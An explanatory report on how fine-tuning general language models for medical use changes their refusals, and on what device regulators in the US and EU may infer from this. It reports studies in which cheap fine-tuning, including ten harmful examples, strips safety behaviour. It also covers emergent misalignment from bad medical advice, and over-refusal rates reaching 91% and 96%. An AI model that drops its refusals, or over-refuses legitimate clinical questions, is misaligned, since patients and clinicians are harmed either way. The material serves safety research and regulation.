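# Regulating fine-tuned medical versions of general AI models

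## Base models, their medical versions and the law on changing a device

Many medical AI products are general-purpose language models that a company has trained further on medical material. They draft clinical notes, answer doctors' questions and talk to patients. The company selling the product usually did not build the underlying model. If the product counts as a medical device, someone generally has to examine it before sale, and each later change to the software may require another examination. It is hard to decide whether further training requires one, because training can change which dangerous requests the product declines as well as its medical knowledge, and a test of clinical accuracy may not show the change in what it declines.

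### How a base model learns to answer and to refuse

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine which token comes next, and training consists of adjusting them. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large panel of experts, puts the time at weeks or months and the hardware at tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build from scratch, so a medical company normally starts from a base model: a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, on which others build. (Engineers sometimes keep that term for the raw output of pre-training. The models that medical companies pick up have mostly been through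 the next stage as well.)

A raw model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the developer trains it on requests paired with good answers, adjusting the weights to make those answers more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often follows, in which people rate the model's outputs and training rewards the kind they rate highly. The developer can also teach the model to refuse harmful requests by mixing some in with the ordinary example requests, each paired with a polite refusal.

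It does not take many. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, added 1,000 such refusals to 20,000 ordinary examples, and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters then refused more than 90% of harmful requests. The cost was that the models also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that merely look harmful, of the type "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. The explanation they offer is that training a model to give reply y to request x also shifts the probability of y for any other request x′, roughly in proportion to how similar the two requests are inside the model:

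ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here K measures how strongly a training step on one request changes the output for the other. K between harmful and harmful-looking requests was high throughout training, so training the model to refuse the harmful ones also made it more likely to refuse the harmful-looking ones. K was measured on only 25 prompts of each kind, but the relation is not specific to refusals. If a company trains a model on thousands of helpful answers about doses, the model would probably also become more likely to give helpful answers to dangerous dosing questions.

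How robust a model's refusals are also depends on how the developer trained it to refuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and found that the method changed how the model computes a refusal. No method combined refusals that were spread beyond a few fragile components, undiminished general ability and the option of correcting refusals with small edits.

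Developers can also train a model to respond to risky requests without flatly refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made this change. Its o3 model, trained to either comply or refuse, supplied all the electrical figures for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request used neutral engineering language, but refused to give the same figures when the wording sounded more sinister. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among three responses: a direct answer, a safe partial answer without operational detail, and a refusal that points to alternatives. The training reward was a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer received no reward however helpful it was.

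### From base developer to hospital

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data. The result, when the data are medical, is a derived model, and the organisation that makes it is the derivative developer. It can adjust all the weights, which for a large model takes a lot of memory. The cheaper way is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. For a weight matrix W the new matrix is

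W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

where B and A are two thin matrices, r (the rank) is their shared narrow dimension and α is a scaling constant. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, the two thin matrices hold 131,072 between them, less than 1% of that.

Fine-tuning can take very little data and training. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of AI agents, the researchers used LoRA at rank 16 to teach refusal from 80 harmful requests with brief refusals and 80 ordinary requests with ordinary answers. They made three passes over these 160 examples, or about sixty updates, then merged the additions into the base weights, leaving the model's size and shape unchanged. Although the additions are small, every later request passes through the altered matrices, whatever its subject. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in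 diabetes care*, list the forgetting of safety behaviour among the documented failures of this kind of tuning.

Pairs of base and derived models are easy to find. In *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models*, Corbeil, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini with its medical version, MediPhi, and Meta's Llama 3 8B with the medical model Med42. In a typical commercial chain, the base developer trains and releases the general model. The derivative developer fine-tunes it, adds standing instructions, content filters and an interface, tests the result for a medical purpose and sells it. A hospital installs it and decides which staff or patients may use it.

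The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its 2024 discussion paper for outside advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, notes that the firms adapting base models are usually not the ones that built them. The adapting firms may therefore struggle to learn how the original developer designed and trained the model, and on what data.

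Control over updates depends on how the base developer releases the model. Anyone who accepts the licence of an open-weight model can download its parameters, run them and alter them. The base developer cannot recall those copies or make anyone adopt a fix. If the base developer hosts the model and sells access over the internet, it can change the model for every customer at once. Kishore and Navaneethan write that monitoring and liability arrangements remain immature for, among other things, models that "are updated silently by vendors".

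### Refusal, over-refusal and the question of doses

The refusal rate is the share of requests a model should decline that it does decline, on a stated test set. Over-refusal is declining a legitimate request, such as a clinician's question about a dose. Besides explicit refusals such as "I can't help", *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, also counts answers that steer the user to a different topic.

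A high refusal rate on dangerous requests is a poor guide to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless ones. On *RefusalBench*, a set of biology prompts, nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous requests, but their refusals of benign ones ranged from 3% to 91%. Across models, safety and over-refusal do tend to rise together. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.878 between safety scores and over-refusal from an earlier benchmark. *Health-ORSC-Bench* itself has 31,920 harmless health questions that are close to harmful ones. On the hardest thousand, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused 81.1% and Alibaba's Qwen-Max refused 0.1%.

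A refusal rate of 95% can be interpreted only alongside the test set and scoring rule that produced it. The hardest thousand questions are those that at least ten of the thirty tested models had refused, so this selection partly explains the high rates. A question counted as harmless if four of seven automated moderators passed it, so some may be harmful. Scoring rules also differ. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) counts only explicit refusals as over-refusal and leaves out partial compliance.

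Medicine needs limits on both errors, and wording is a poor guide to which requests are dangerous. *CLINIC* (2025), a benchmark of medical models, treats a request to define the lethal dose of morphine as medically safe because the term has an ordinary clinical meaning. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tests models on dangerous requests that look like consultation, teaching or emergency care. The same request can also be safe from one user and dangerous from another. For example, someone might ask how much extra morphine a patient already on a stated dose can have for a surge of pain. A palliative care nurse needs the number and may do harm without it, but it could kill a patient at home who has misread the label or not mentioned another sedative they take. The model receives the same text in both cases unless the product also supplies information about the user.

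For this reason Corbeil and colleagues judge safety separately for each kind of user. Their rules for patients bar the model from suggesting dosages, and their test for clinicians draws on the American Medical Association's code of ethics. Refusing every request would not solve the problem because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, people who are repeatedly refused may turn to less reliable sources.

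### Device law in outline

Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, prevent or otherwise manage disease. US law calls this purpose the "intended use", and EU law calls it the "intended purpose". In the United States, evidence of that intent can include the maker's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which it is distributed. A general-purpose model normally has no medical intended use, so its developer does not become a device maker merely because doctors consult it. However, a firm that builds the model into a product for treating patients can become a device maker.

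Countries differ on which software counts as a medical device. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) classes software that turns a consultation into a clinical note as not a device in the United States, probably one in the United Kingdom and possibly one in the EU. Generative models also make a product's regulatory status less clear than it used to be. The FDA gives the example of an app that looks up known interactions between a herb and a drug, which is so low in risk that the agency generally does not enforce device requirements against it. A generative version sold for the same purpose might also recommend a different combination, which is treatment advice.

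Device law sorts products into risk classes, three in the United States and four in the EU, and demands more evidence as the risk rises. The duties fall on the manufacturer, the party responsible for the finished device, even when it buys in a component. Under the guidance on off-the-shelf software that the FDA quotes, a manufacturer that gives up control of such software "still bears the responsibility for the continued safe and effective performance" of the device. Except for the lowest-risk products, an outside body reviews the evidence before sale. In the United States this is mainly the FDA, and in the EU it is usually a notified body, an independent organisation designated for the task. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor how the device performs and report serious problems. The FDA expects this monitoring to matter more for generative products, because nobody can test every input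 that users might type.

Under most regimes, a change that could affect a device's safety or performance may need fresh review, and the manufacturer must assess whether it does before releasing the change. The threshold for review differs by country. This approach worked reasonably well for software that stays fixed between releases, because hospitals used the same version the reviewer had examined. Engineers could also list the lines of code they had altered, trace which functions those lines affected and repeat the relevant tests.

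A fine-tuned model still has numbered releases, but engineers mostly cannot trace how a change to its weights will affect its answers. They have to test the model, and the tests cover only what someone thought to include. Ong and colleagues warn that reviewers might accept fine-tuning as a low-risk design iteration on a familiar base model when it has considerably changed the risks. They also list the unknown effect of new base-model versions among the problems for regulators. If the base model is hosted, the device could also change without any release by its manufacturer. By November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any "unlocked" AI device, meaning one whose model continues to learn in use.

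### An invented example: the medicines assistant

In this invented example, a company fine-tunes an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of clinical dialogue, a very small fraction of the base model's pre-training data. It sells the fine-tuned model as an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines. Assume that the intended use makes the assistant a medical device, that the company is its manufacturer, and that it has passed any review the law requires. The company later makes one of two changes, and the second has a variant in which the base developer hosts the model.

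| | Change A | Change B | Change B, hosted variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The company fine-tunes again on new data | The company moves to a newer version of the base model and repeats its fine-tuning | The base developer alters the model or retires it |
| Who decides | The company | The company | The base developer |
| Can the company keep the old version? | Yes | Yes, it holds a copy | Only while the base developer offers it |

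After each change, the assistant's clinical accuracy rises, but its refusal rate on dangerous dosing requests falls from 95% to 90%, so the share it does not refuse doubles from 5% to 10%. The higher accuracy and the lower refusal rate may well have the same cause. A model that has become more likely to answer will decline fewer dangerous requests and also fewer legitimate questions, which can raise its accuracy score.

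The company could also miss the fall or dismiss it. On a test set of 200 dangerous requests, refusals would drop from 190 to 180. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, that difference is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance. With 1,000 requests, the same percentage fall would be more than four standard errors and hard to attribute to chance. In either case, the company would need to have kept the test set and to run it again after the change, and in the hosted variant it may not know that a change has occurred.

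## Medical fine-tunes compared with their base models

The medicines assistant whose refusals fell from 95% to 90% was a hypothetical example. When real medical models have been compared with their base models, the results have varied far more widely. Some medical models responded more safely than their base models. One gave unsafe answers to 61% of a set of dangerous medical questions, compared with less than 2% for its base model.

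The first clear evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests came in 2023, from Qi and colleagues' *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content also weakened refusal, to a lesser extent. This second finding is the relevant one for medicine, because developers of medical versions have no reason to train on harmful requests.

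### One base model, several outcomes

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* tests 15 models on MedHarm, a set of 1,100 dangerous medical queries. There are 110 in each of ten categories, such as covert poisoning, lethal dosing and harm to a fetus. Some queries ask outright and some use role play or fiction. About 40% have a professional or forensic framing, for example a question that is supposedly for a toxicology report. An automated grader marked an answer unsafe if it contained any unsafe medical content, even partial or hedged. Four of the medical models have a general counterpart in the same results:

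| General model | Unsafe answers | Medical model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | 22.6% |

The three Llama derivatives differ from one another far more than the two general models do. The two Aloe models are 1.3 points apart, although their general counterparts were 19 points apart. The rise for the Qwen version of Aloe is about one standard error, so it could be chance. In this small sample, how developers trained the medical model mattered more than which model they started from.

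In any of these pairs, the developer of the medical model may have started from the chat version of the general model or from the raw pre-trained weights, which have had no refusal training. If they started from the raw weights, a comparison with the chat version reflects safety training that the medical model never had, as well as any that fine-tuning removed. The result for a patient is the same whether safety training was absent or removed, but the remedy differs.

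The grader also recorded whether an unsafe answer contained concrete, usable instructions. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* concludes that medical training can make unsafe answers more usable, but its figures give little support for this. About 90% of the unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were usable, compared with 85% for its Aloe version and 78% for UltraMedical. The number of unsafe answers changed much more than the share that were usable.

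UltraMedical did better in another setting. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* compares 14 medical models with their general counterparts as controllers of a simulated hospital robot. Each model received a description of a patient room and 11 robot skills, then one of 270 harmful instructions, such as giving one patient the medicine labelled for another. It could refuse or reply with commands for the robot. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether the response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

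Seven of the 14 medical models had a lower violation rate than their counterparts. The average was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than the general model in its 4-billion-parameter version and safer in its 27-billion-parameter version.

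The two results for UltraMedical are less contradictory than they look, because a medical version had much more room to improve in the robot study than on MedHarm. Every Llama model in the robot study had a violation rate above 60%, while the Llama base was already at 1.6% on MedHarm. A possible reason for the high rates, according to the robot study, is that models tend to refuse less reliably when they must reply in a structured format, such as robot commands. A medical model could also score as safer because it had become worse at operating the robot. The study's check for over-refusal would not detect this, since it counts only explicit refusals. Either way, a finding that a model is safer than its base applies only to a particular test and use, so UltraMedical's robot results are not evidence that a chatbot for patients would be safe.

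### Changes that a refusal rate does not show

A derived model can also differ from its base model in how it answers questions. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) put 200 real patient questions to three medical and three general models. Three automated judges looked for six kinds of risky wording: instructions to start or stop a treatment, warnings against combining drugs, doses, advice on how urgently to seek care, directions involving high-alert medicines such as insulin, and overconfident claims. They rated each kind from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if the patient acted on it, and an answer's overall score was its highest rating.

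The average overall scores were nearly the same, between 1.24 and 1.43 for all six models, but the kinds of risk differed. BioMistral scored 0.15 points lower than the general Mistral model on high-alert medicines and 0.20 higher on overconfident claims. OpenBioLLM scored 0.17 lower than Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on doses and 0.26 higher on overconfidence. Med42 scored 0.13 lower than Llama 3.1 on doses, with no significant difference in overconfidence. Doshi suggests that training explains the difference. BioMistral and OpenBioLLM were further pre-trained on biomedical text, which is written in a confident register, whereas Med42 was trained on clinical instructions.

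That explanation is plausible, but the design cannot establish it because none of the three pairs compares a medical model with the exact model it was fine-tuned from. OpenBioLLM comes from Llama 3, not Phi, Med42 comes from Llama 3, not Llama 3.1, and BioMistral comes from an earlier Mistral release than the one tested. The judges also agreed least on the two categories that the main result depends on. Their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medicines, compared with 0.71 for doses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

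Across 300 answers, the risk score had almost no correlation with the rate of factual omissions and errors (−0.065). This side finding may be the most useful result for device testing, because it means a manufacturer that tests only for accuracy would learn little about this kind of risk.

Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, found something similar with a closer comparison. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a medically fine-tuned version of it and five other models on 240 clinical cases. Each model was given every case twice, once as a clean summary and once in a form closer to real conversation, with irrelevant detail, emotional language, a jumbled sequence of events or a patient who contradicts the test results. On the clean versions of the noise test, all seven models identified between 92.5%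 and 95% of the relevant information.

The fine-tuned version was worse than Qwen3-8B on every safety dimension measured. The biggest drop came when patients contradicted the evidence, for example by denying that they drank when their blood tests pointed to alcohol. Qwen3-8B abandoned a correct judgement in 9 of 33 cases and the fine-tuned version in 14 of 28. With so few cases, the gap is only about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive at best on its own. On a test of clinical priorities, the reversal rate was 21% for Qwen3-8B and 29% for the fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned version also scored lowest of the seven models for treating patients consistently when only their demographic details changed.

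These measures are relevant to dangerous requests, although none of them is a refusal rate. A model that drops a correct judgement when the patient disputes it may end up answering a question it should have declined.

### How harmless data weakens refusal

A model may refuse fewer requests after fine-tuning because it has become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them internally but the distinction has less influence on its answers. The refusal rate alone can't show which explanation is correct. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to determine this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*.

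Each layer of a language model turns every input token into a long list of numbers, the model's internal state at that token. The input to a chat model consists of the user's request followed by a few fixed marker tokens that signal the start of the assistant's turn. Cao and colleagues read the internal state at the last token of the request, by which point the model has processed all of it, and at the last marker token, where the model computes the first word of its answer.

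For each original model they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state and uses it to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then froze the probe and applied it to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Freezing matters because a new probe might find the information in some new form that the rest of the model no longer uses. The measure of separation was

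d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

They divided d′ in the fine-tuned model by d′ in the original, so a ratio of 1 means the probe separates the two groups equally well in both models.

At the last token of the request, the ratio stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including a version of Mistral AI's Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last marker token, the median ratio was 0.38 in the 84 versions whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points, and 0.87 in the others. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while the harmless ones had stayed where they were.

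A request for instructions on robbing a bank illustrates the drift. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, this request scored 1.02 at the last marker token in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the model refused. After fine-tuning on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, the request scored 0.52 and the model began to write a plan for the robbery. After the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 1.01 and the model still refused.

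Fine-tuning makes the helpful answers in the training data more probable from their first word. The model computes that word from its state at the last marker token, so training probably changes this state, even for harmful requests. The model's earlier processing likely still registers such requests as harmful, but the state at the last marker token would then look more like the one that precedes ordinary help, making the model more likely to start helping. This fits the relation that Lu and colleagues describe, in which training on one request shifts the model's answers to similar ones.

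The change comes early. In the runs that ended with weaker refusal, the median ratio at the last marker token was already 0.50 after 200 training examples, and compliance with harmful requests had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points.

The more a version's compliance had risen, the lower its ratio at the last marker token (a rank correlation of −0.87), and the harmful requests that a model answered had drifted further than those it refused. Cao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the drift causes the loss of refusal. A control probe for request length, an unrelated property, also lost some separation at the last marker token, so part of the change is a general effect of training. On requests from sources outside the probe's training data, the ratio at the end of the request was 0.84 in the versions with weaker refusal, so less of the distinction survived there.

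The effect on refusal depended heavily on the type of training data. Across the seven main models, fine-tuning with LoRA on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs. Dolly, another set of general instructions, did so in 18 of 21 runs, and a set of programming instructions did so in 15. Mathematics problems weakened refusal in only one of the seven models. The training method also mattered. Adjusting all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the three instruction sets left it complying with 54% to 84% of harmful requests, compared with 34% to 59% with LoRA.

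### Two results on medical exam questions

Only one of the five training sets, MedQA, was medical. It consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and training on it did almost no damage in these experiments. However, Asif and Amiri (2026) report in *RefusalGuard* that training the same Llama model on MedQA led it to comply with about a third of harmful requests.

| | Cao and colleagues | Asif and Amiri |
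|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Method | LoRA, rank 16, attention weights only | LoRA, rank not given |
| Amount of training | 1,600 examples in 200 steps, three runs | Not given |
| Harmful requests | AdvBench, HarmBench | AdvBench, DirectHarm4, JailbreakBench |
| Compliance before training | 0.7% | 7% at the start of a separate training run |
| After MedQA | 1.0–1.4% | 33–38% |
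| After GSM8K | 0.3% | 34–39% |
| After general instructions | 34–59% | 35–40% |

Neither the base model nor the broad method can explain the gap between the two teams' results. The choice of harmful requests explains little of it, since both teams used AdvBench, on which Asif and Amiri report 35%. The same gap appears after training on mathematics problems, so it is not specific to medical training, but the two sets of results roughly agree after training on general instructions.

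The remaining possible explanations are how heavily each team trained the model, how they formatted the examples and how they graded the answers. Heavier training is the most likely. In a separate record of one ordinary fine-tuning run, Asif and Amiri show compliance rising from 7% at the start to 17% at checkpoint 200 and 41% at checkpoint 1,000. If the checkpoint numbers count training steps, Cao and colleagues stopped training before much of the damage would have occurred.

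Differences in grading probably explain part of the gap, since the original Llama model complied with 7% of harmful requests in one study and 0.7% in the other. In the RefusalGuard results, compliance and refusal always add up to 100%, so an answer that neither refuses nor helps must be counted as one or the other. Cao and colleagues count such answers as safe. But this difference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points, because the RefusalGuard grader also gave 42% of the AdvBench answers a harm rating at or near the maximum. A rerun with a published recipe would be needed to settle the question.

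For light training, the result from Cao and colleagues is the better supported. They ran MedQA training 24 times on eight models. Compliance fell in 16 runs and never rose by more than four points. These runs don't establish that medical data in general is safe, because an exam question has a fixed format and one correct answer, which makes it more like a mathematics problem than a conversation. A company building an assistant for patients would train on dialogues and free-form answers, which are closer in form to Alpaca and Dolly, the two sets that weakened refusal most often.

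### Training on bad medical advice

Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal, but fine-tuning on wrong data can have broader effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. The paper's title is now the name for this general pattern, in which training on bad data in one narrow area causes bad behaviour in many others. Later that year Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with bad medical advice, among other data sets. Their models gave misaligned answers to up to 40% of open-ended questions on other subjects, while 99% of their answers remained coherent. The effect appeared in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. The training data in these experiments was deliberately bad, and a company would probably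 notice a model trained that way because its medical answers would be wrong too. It is harder to tell whether a mostly sound data set with a minority of bad answers produces a milder version of the effect, which matters to companies that train on forum posts or on dialogues written by another model.

### Keeping refusal during fine-tuning

Asif and Amiri designed RefusalGuard to let a model learn a new task without disturbing refusal. Before training starts, the method identifies a small set of directions in the internal state that go with refusing. It then leaves the model's weights alone and trains small edits to the internal states instead, with a penalty on any edit along those directions:

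loss = task loss + λ · ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

Here h is the internal state before the edit and h̃ the state after it. P keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty does not apply to edits in any other direction, so the model can still learn.

After training on MedQA, the Llama model complied with 4% to 5% of harmful requests with RefusalGuard, against 33% to 38% with LoRA. Its accuracy on MedQA was 77.5% with RefusalGuard and 79.2% with LoRA. In a harsher test with ten harmful training examples, compliance was 2% or less with RefusalGuard, about 70% to 75% with LoRA, and between 11% and 27% with two rival methods. The accuracy gap was larger in that test, with RefusalGuard scoring 67% on mathematics problems and LoRA 76%.

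With no penalty (λ = 0), compliance with harmful requests reached 41%. With λ at 0.1, it was 12%, and performance on ordinary tasks fell by less than one point. Cao and colleagues showed only that refusal and the internal state change together. In these experiments, holding part of the internal state in place preserved much of the refusal, which is better evidence that the change in state is a cause of the loss of refusal.

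RefusalGuard is a promising but unproven remedy for medical products. After MedQA training with RefusalGuard, the model refused about 95% of harmful requests, yet between 24% and 27% of its responses received a harm rating at or near the maximum. A refusal should not score that high, so at least one of the two measures is unreliable. The experiments also include no legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about morphine, and a method that preserves refusal may preserve or increase over-refusal of such requests. The derivative developer also needs access to the model's internal states, which open-weight models provide but hosted fine-tuning services usually do not.

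Simpler safeguards also have problems. In the robot study, adding a reminder to the 17 least safe models' prompts that they should behave responsibly lowered their average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The smaller version of MedGemma refused 7% of harmless instructions without the reminder and 96% with it.

Separate filters that screen requests catch more. On MedHarm, Meta's Llama Guard blocked 98.6% of the dangerous queries, but it also blocked 7.4% of 1,000 harmless clinical questions, including one about which drugs relieve breathing distress in dying patients. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked only 0.2% of the harmless questions but missed more than half of the dangerous ones. One advantage for a manufacturer is that fine-tuning the main model does not change the filter.

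The finding that a derived model still represents harm internally could lead to another kind of filter. A probe trained on the base model could monitor the derived model's internal activations and flag harmful requests, whatever the model was about to answer. Cao and colleagues suggest this use, and their probes, applied without retraining, worked almost perfectly on requests like those in their training set. They were much less reliable at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that look harmful, which are the hard cases in medicine.

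### What a regulator may infer

Most of this evidence comes from small open-weight models. The medical models tested on MedHarm had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model Cao and colleagues fine-tuned had 32 billion. None of the studies that compared medical models with general ones included a medical version of a leading proprietary model. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to only 0.2% of MedHarm queries, but it is unknown how much of that safety would remain after medical training.

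Automated graders produced nearly all the numbers. In the robot study, GPT models wrote the instructions and judged the responses, and the researchers checked 45 responses by hand. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* names GPT-5 as its grader in one place and GPT-5-mini in another. Comparisons within a study should be more reliable than absolute rates, since the same grader scored both models. The differences on MedHarm between the Llama base and its Aloe and UltraMedical versions are too large for grading noise to explain.

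The choice of requests is a more serious limitation. The experiments on the mechanism used general harms such as bank robbery and fraud. MedHarm is medical, but most of its queries come from someone who wants to hurt a person or evade detection. Few resemble the case that should most worry the maker of a medicines assistant, in which a well-meaning patient at home has misread a label and asks how much more to take. The studies also tested models without the standing instructions and filters of a finished product, so they show what can happen to the model itself but not how often patients encounter the result.

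Even with those limits, the evidence is strong enough to show that a good safety score for a base model does not predict a good score for its derivatives. On MedHarm, one base model scored 1.6%, while three medical versions of it scored 4.8%, 23.9% and 61.2%. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern under more controlled conditions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a larger Qwen model both complied with 0.7% of harmful requests at first. After identical training on Alpaca, the Llama model complied with 34% to 59% and the Qwen model with 17% to 22%. Across all eight of their models, the rank correlation between compliance before and after that training works out at only about 0.23. A bad score may be more informative than a good one. Ministral-8B had the worst score before training, at 24%, and the worst afterwards.

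Approving a training recipe does not ensure that every model trained with it is equally safe. Runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples, ended a median of 5 points apart in compliance with harmful requests, and 26 points apart in one case. A company that repeats its approved fine-tuning on the same data could therefore release a noticeably less safe model without changing anything it would think to report. Testing should cover each set of weights that the company intends to release.

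Training on free-form conversations is riskier than training on exam questions, and adjusting all the weights is riskier than a light LoRA run. A reviewer could ask about the training data and method before seeing any test results. For open-weight models, the frozen probe can serve as a quick first check, because its reading at the last marker token ranked versions of the same base model fairly well by how much refusal they had lost. The probe does not give a compliance rate, and its scale differs between base models, so it can flag a version for closer testing but cannot establish that a version is safe.

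The closer testing would put the same requests to the base model, the authorised version and the new version. This is relevant to the safety tests that the FDA proposed in its 2026 discussion paper. A useful test set would contain enough dangerous dosing questions, in the words patients use, to detect a fall of a few points in the refusal rate. It would also need legitimate questions from clinicians, because a manufacturer that had to report only its refusal rate could restore it by making the product refuse those questions too.

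## MedGemma and UpDoc, a development tool and a cleared device

A regulator can ask for tests of refusal only if the product is a medical device, and two products show roughly where that category begins in the United States. Google publishes MedGemma, a medical language model, for developers to build on, and warns against using its answers directly in patient care. UpDoc is an app that tells people with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. The FDA cleared it in December 2025, and its maker describes it as the first cleared medical software in which patients interact with a large language model.

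### A medical model meant for developers

Google made MedGemma by taking Gemma 3, its general open-weight model, and training it further on medical text, question-and-answer pairs, health records and images such as chest X-rays. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* covers three versions, one with 4 billion parameters and two with 27 billion. A company that fine-tunes MedGemma for a product adds a second round of medical training, and either round can change which requests the model refuses. Google Research's *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, which announced a newer version, reports millions of downloads and hundreds of variants made by users.

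Google's medical training mostly improved the model's medical scores. On the MedQA exam questions, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 64.4%, compared with 50.7% for the Gemma model of the same size. But one medical score fell, from Gemma's 70.9 to MedGemma's 67.6, on questions about artificial patient records.

Google published much less about safety. Its testers tried to provoke four kinds of harmful output, including medical harm. Google reports "minimal policy violations" but gives no rates, comparison with Gemma 3 or measure of over-refusal. Its one-sentence summary of the results by category leaves out only medical harm. A derivative developer who wants to know how MedGemma's refusals differ from Gemma's has to measure the difference, which may depend on the version, as it did in the hospital robot study.

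Google offers MedGemma as a starting point for developers in health care and the life sciences. It does not intend the model's outputs to "directly inform clinical diagnosis, patient management decisions, treatment recommendations" or anything else in clinical practice. Google has not evaluated MedGemma on multi-turn conversations, which matters for a medicines assistant because patients ask follow-up questions. It also warns that MedGemma may be more sensitive than Gemma 3 to the wording of a prompt.

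Developers must adapt the model and validate it for their own purpose. Google asks them to use data that represent the patients, conditions and equipment of the intended setting. It also recommends test data that have never been public, because pre-training may have included public test questions. None of this advice concerns refusals, so a developer could follow all of it without testing the finished model with a dangerous dosing request.

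For regulated devices that need strict change control, Google's *Frequently asked questions* page recommends running an open-weight model on the developer's own systems instead of using the hosted Gemini models. In July 2025, seven weeks after MedGemma's first release, Google added a marker that had been missing from the vocabulary of the 4-billion-parameter version and whose absence had slightly degraded its work with images. Anyone who had already downloaded the model kept the fault until they chose to replace the file. Manufacturers need that control over when the model changes because they must test every change before release.

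### The duties that Google passes on

Google licenses MedGemma under its *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024). Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must seek authorisation from the health regulator where the law requires it, and must impose Google's restrictions on their own users. One of these restrictions bars any use of the model that could lead a health regulator to regard Google as the manufacturer of a medical device.

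Google supplies the model "as is". Licensees must indemnify Google against claims, including regulatory proceedings, that arise from injuries caused by their use of the model. Google may also end the licence if it reasonably concludes that a licensee's actions may lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer. The licensee must then delete every copy of MedGemma and every model derived from it. A company that sells an authorised device to hospitals could hardly ignore a termination notice, and it could lose the right to its own product without having meant to break any term.

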